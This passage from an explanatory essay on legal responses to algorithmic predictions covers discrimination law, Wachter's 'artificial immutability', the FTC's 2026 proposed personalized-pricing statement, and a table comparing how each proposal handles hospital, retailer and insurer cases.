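Someone who thinks the real wrong is unequal treatment may see no need for new privacy rules. Discrimination law applies regardless of who made a prediction or what data they used, and courts have applied it for decades. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can break the law by rejecting a healthy applicant because it believes she has an impairment. This rule could help some of the 475 healthy people with Alice's pattern.

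Discrimination law can protect neighbourhoods too. An electricity company placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained. In 2015 the CJEU held that the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her as well, because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours.

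The insurer would be in a similar position if its high-priced postcodes were mostly home to an ethnic minority, though it could try to justify the prices by pointing to its costs. If the high-priced postcodes had nothing in common except high medical bills, the residents would have no claim.

The law protects a group created by an algorithm only if it corresponds to one the law already recognises. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, finds that this is rare in practice and argues that the resulting gap in protection is large. The Oxford Internet Institute, where she works, gives examples of unprotected groups, such as video gamers, gamblers and people who use a particular browser. Companies can use such groups to decide on loans and job applications.

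Lawyers often say the law protects race and sex because people cannot change them. Alice can change what she buys, so by that reasoning her buying pattern deserves no protection. Wachter replies that a group made by an algorithm can be just as hard to leave, because its members cannot see what put them in it and the criteria may change before they find out. She calls this artificial immutability.

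The idea fits Alice's basket well but the postcode price less well, because a customer can easily learn that her address counts against her, even if moving house would be absurd. Extending discrimination law this far would also let people challenge almost any way of sorting customers, and courts would need a test for which criteria are reasonable. That test might look much like the justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt would require beforehand.

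### Telling customers that a price is personal

In August 2026 the FTC proposed how to apply its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices to one use of predictions, setting personalized prices. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) covers products whose price people reasonably expect to be the same for everyone, such as goods on a supermarket shelf. Under the proposal, a shop that uses personal data to set these prices should say clearly that the price is personalized, on what basis it set the price and what types of data it used. The FTC thinks that failing to disclose this would probably break the law, because customers who don't know about the practice cannot avoid it by shopping elsewhere.

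If the retailer raised Alice's price because of the 46%, it would have to tell her that the price was personalised. Saying "based on your purchases" might not be enough, because the FTC says a customer may be deceived if she thinks she is getting a discount for her purchase history but is paying more because of her disposable income. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) adds that the FTC's statement also covers companies that set prices from data without checking that people agreed to have it collected for that purpose.

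The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing outright. It lists insurance and credit among the products whose prices necessarily vary from person to person, so the postcode price is outside the proposal. The FTC also cites research suggesting that personalised prices raise profits, help some customers at the expense of others, and become less likely to benefit customers as companies get better at setting them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the FTC should go beyond disclosure and limit businesses' harmful uses of personal data.

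The proposal binds nobody yet. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish it for comment, and according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, it neither creates a rule nor bans anything. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports a statement on its last page that it confers no rights and binds neither the FTC nor the public. So even under a final version, the FTC would have to prove in each case that a company had acted unfairly or deceptively. The FTC took comments until September 25 and had issued no final version by early December.

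The FTC is still finding out how common personalized pricing is. On October 28 it ordered nine companies, including Target, Walmart and Uber, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each company has 45 days to answer after receiving its order, and that the inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

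### The three cases under each proposal

The last column of the table concerns a woman whom a shop scores as probably pregnant and then treats like everyone else.

| Proposal | Hospital warns a patient | Shop sends baby coupons | Insurer prices by postcode | Woman scored, then treated like everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | Allowed once the hospital justifies the model | Probably blocked | Allowed if the insurer can justify it | Protected if an invasion of privacy is enough |
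| Purpose limits on models | Allowed if the model was made for medical care | Blocked if the model was made for something else | Allowed if the model was made for pricing | Protected only against reused models |
| Due process | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after a hearing | Hardly protected, since she has nothing to appeal |
| Regulation by harm and risk | Allowed | Depends on the estimated harm | Depends on the estimated harm | Protected if the score is risky enough |
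| Discrimination law | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked only if postcode stands in for a protected trait | Not protected |
| FTC pricing statement | Not covered | Perhaps allowed with a disclosure | Not covered | Not protected |

The rules that apply earliest are also the most likely to hinder the hospital. A small clinic may have too few patients to show that a model is reliable for them. A purpose limit would stop a hospital from using a retailer's model even if it detected an illness earlier than the hospital's own model.

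A disclosure rule could harm the woman who gets the coupons. If personalised coupons count as personalised prices, the shop might have to print on them that it chose the discount because she seems to be pregnant. Target mixed its baby offers with offers for lawn mowers to hide this, but the notice would reveal it to anyone who opened the envelope, including her father.

### When nobody acts on the prediction

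The woman in the last column would have to rely on the first two proposals or on Solove's. The right to reasonable inferences covers her only if a law applies it to every inference that invades privacy. Wachter and Mittelstadt consider also requiring that the inference be hard to verify and lead to an important decision. They think this would probably set the threshold too high, but they don't settle the question. The purpose limit covers her only if the shop got its model from elsewhere. Solove's approach covers her to the extent that the score is dangerous while it is stored but not used.

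Even a prediction that nobody has used can be quite dangerous. Target had a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. Hackers could steal such a list, a later owner of the company could sell it, and police in a state that bans abortion could demand it. A rule about how the shop treats its customers would not stop any of them. This is the best practical argument for restricting the prediction itself. It is strongest when others could do serious harm with the prediction and the company has no good reason to make it, which describes the shop much better than the hospital.

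The insurer's case is different because the harm comes almost entirely from the price. The Affordable Care Act already handles this well for American health insurance, by letting insurers vary the premiums of individuals and small firms only by age, area, family size and tobacco use. An insurer that learned of Alice's 46% could not charge her more because of it, regardless of how accurate the figure was or whose records it came from. Insurers can still charge by area, but the areas are usually much larger than a postcode.

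A law can also combine both kinds of rule and apply them only to certain organisations. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act restricts employers in both ways but leaves doctors free to test their patients. Washington's health data law would likewise require the shop to get the woman's consent before inferring that she is pregnant, while the hospital could keep following the separate federal rules for health care.
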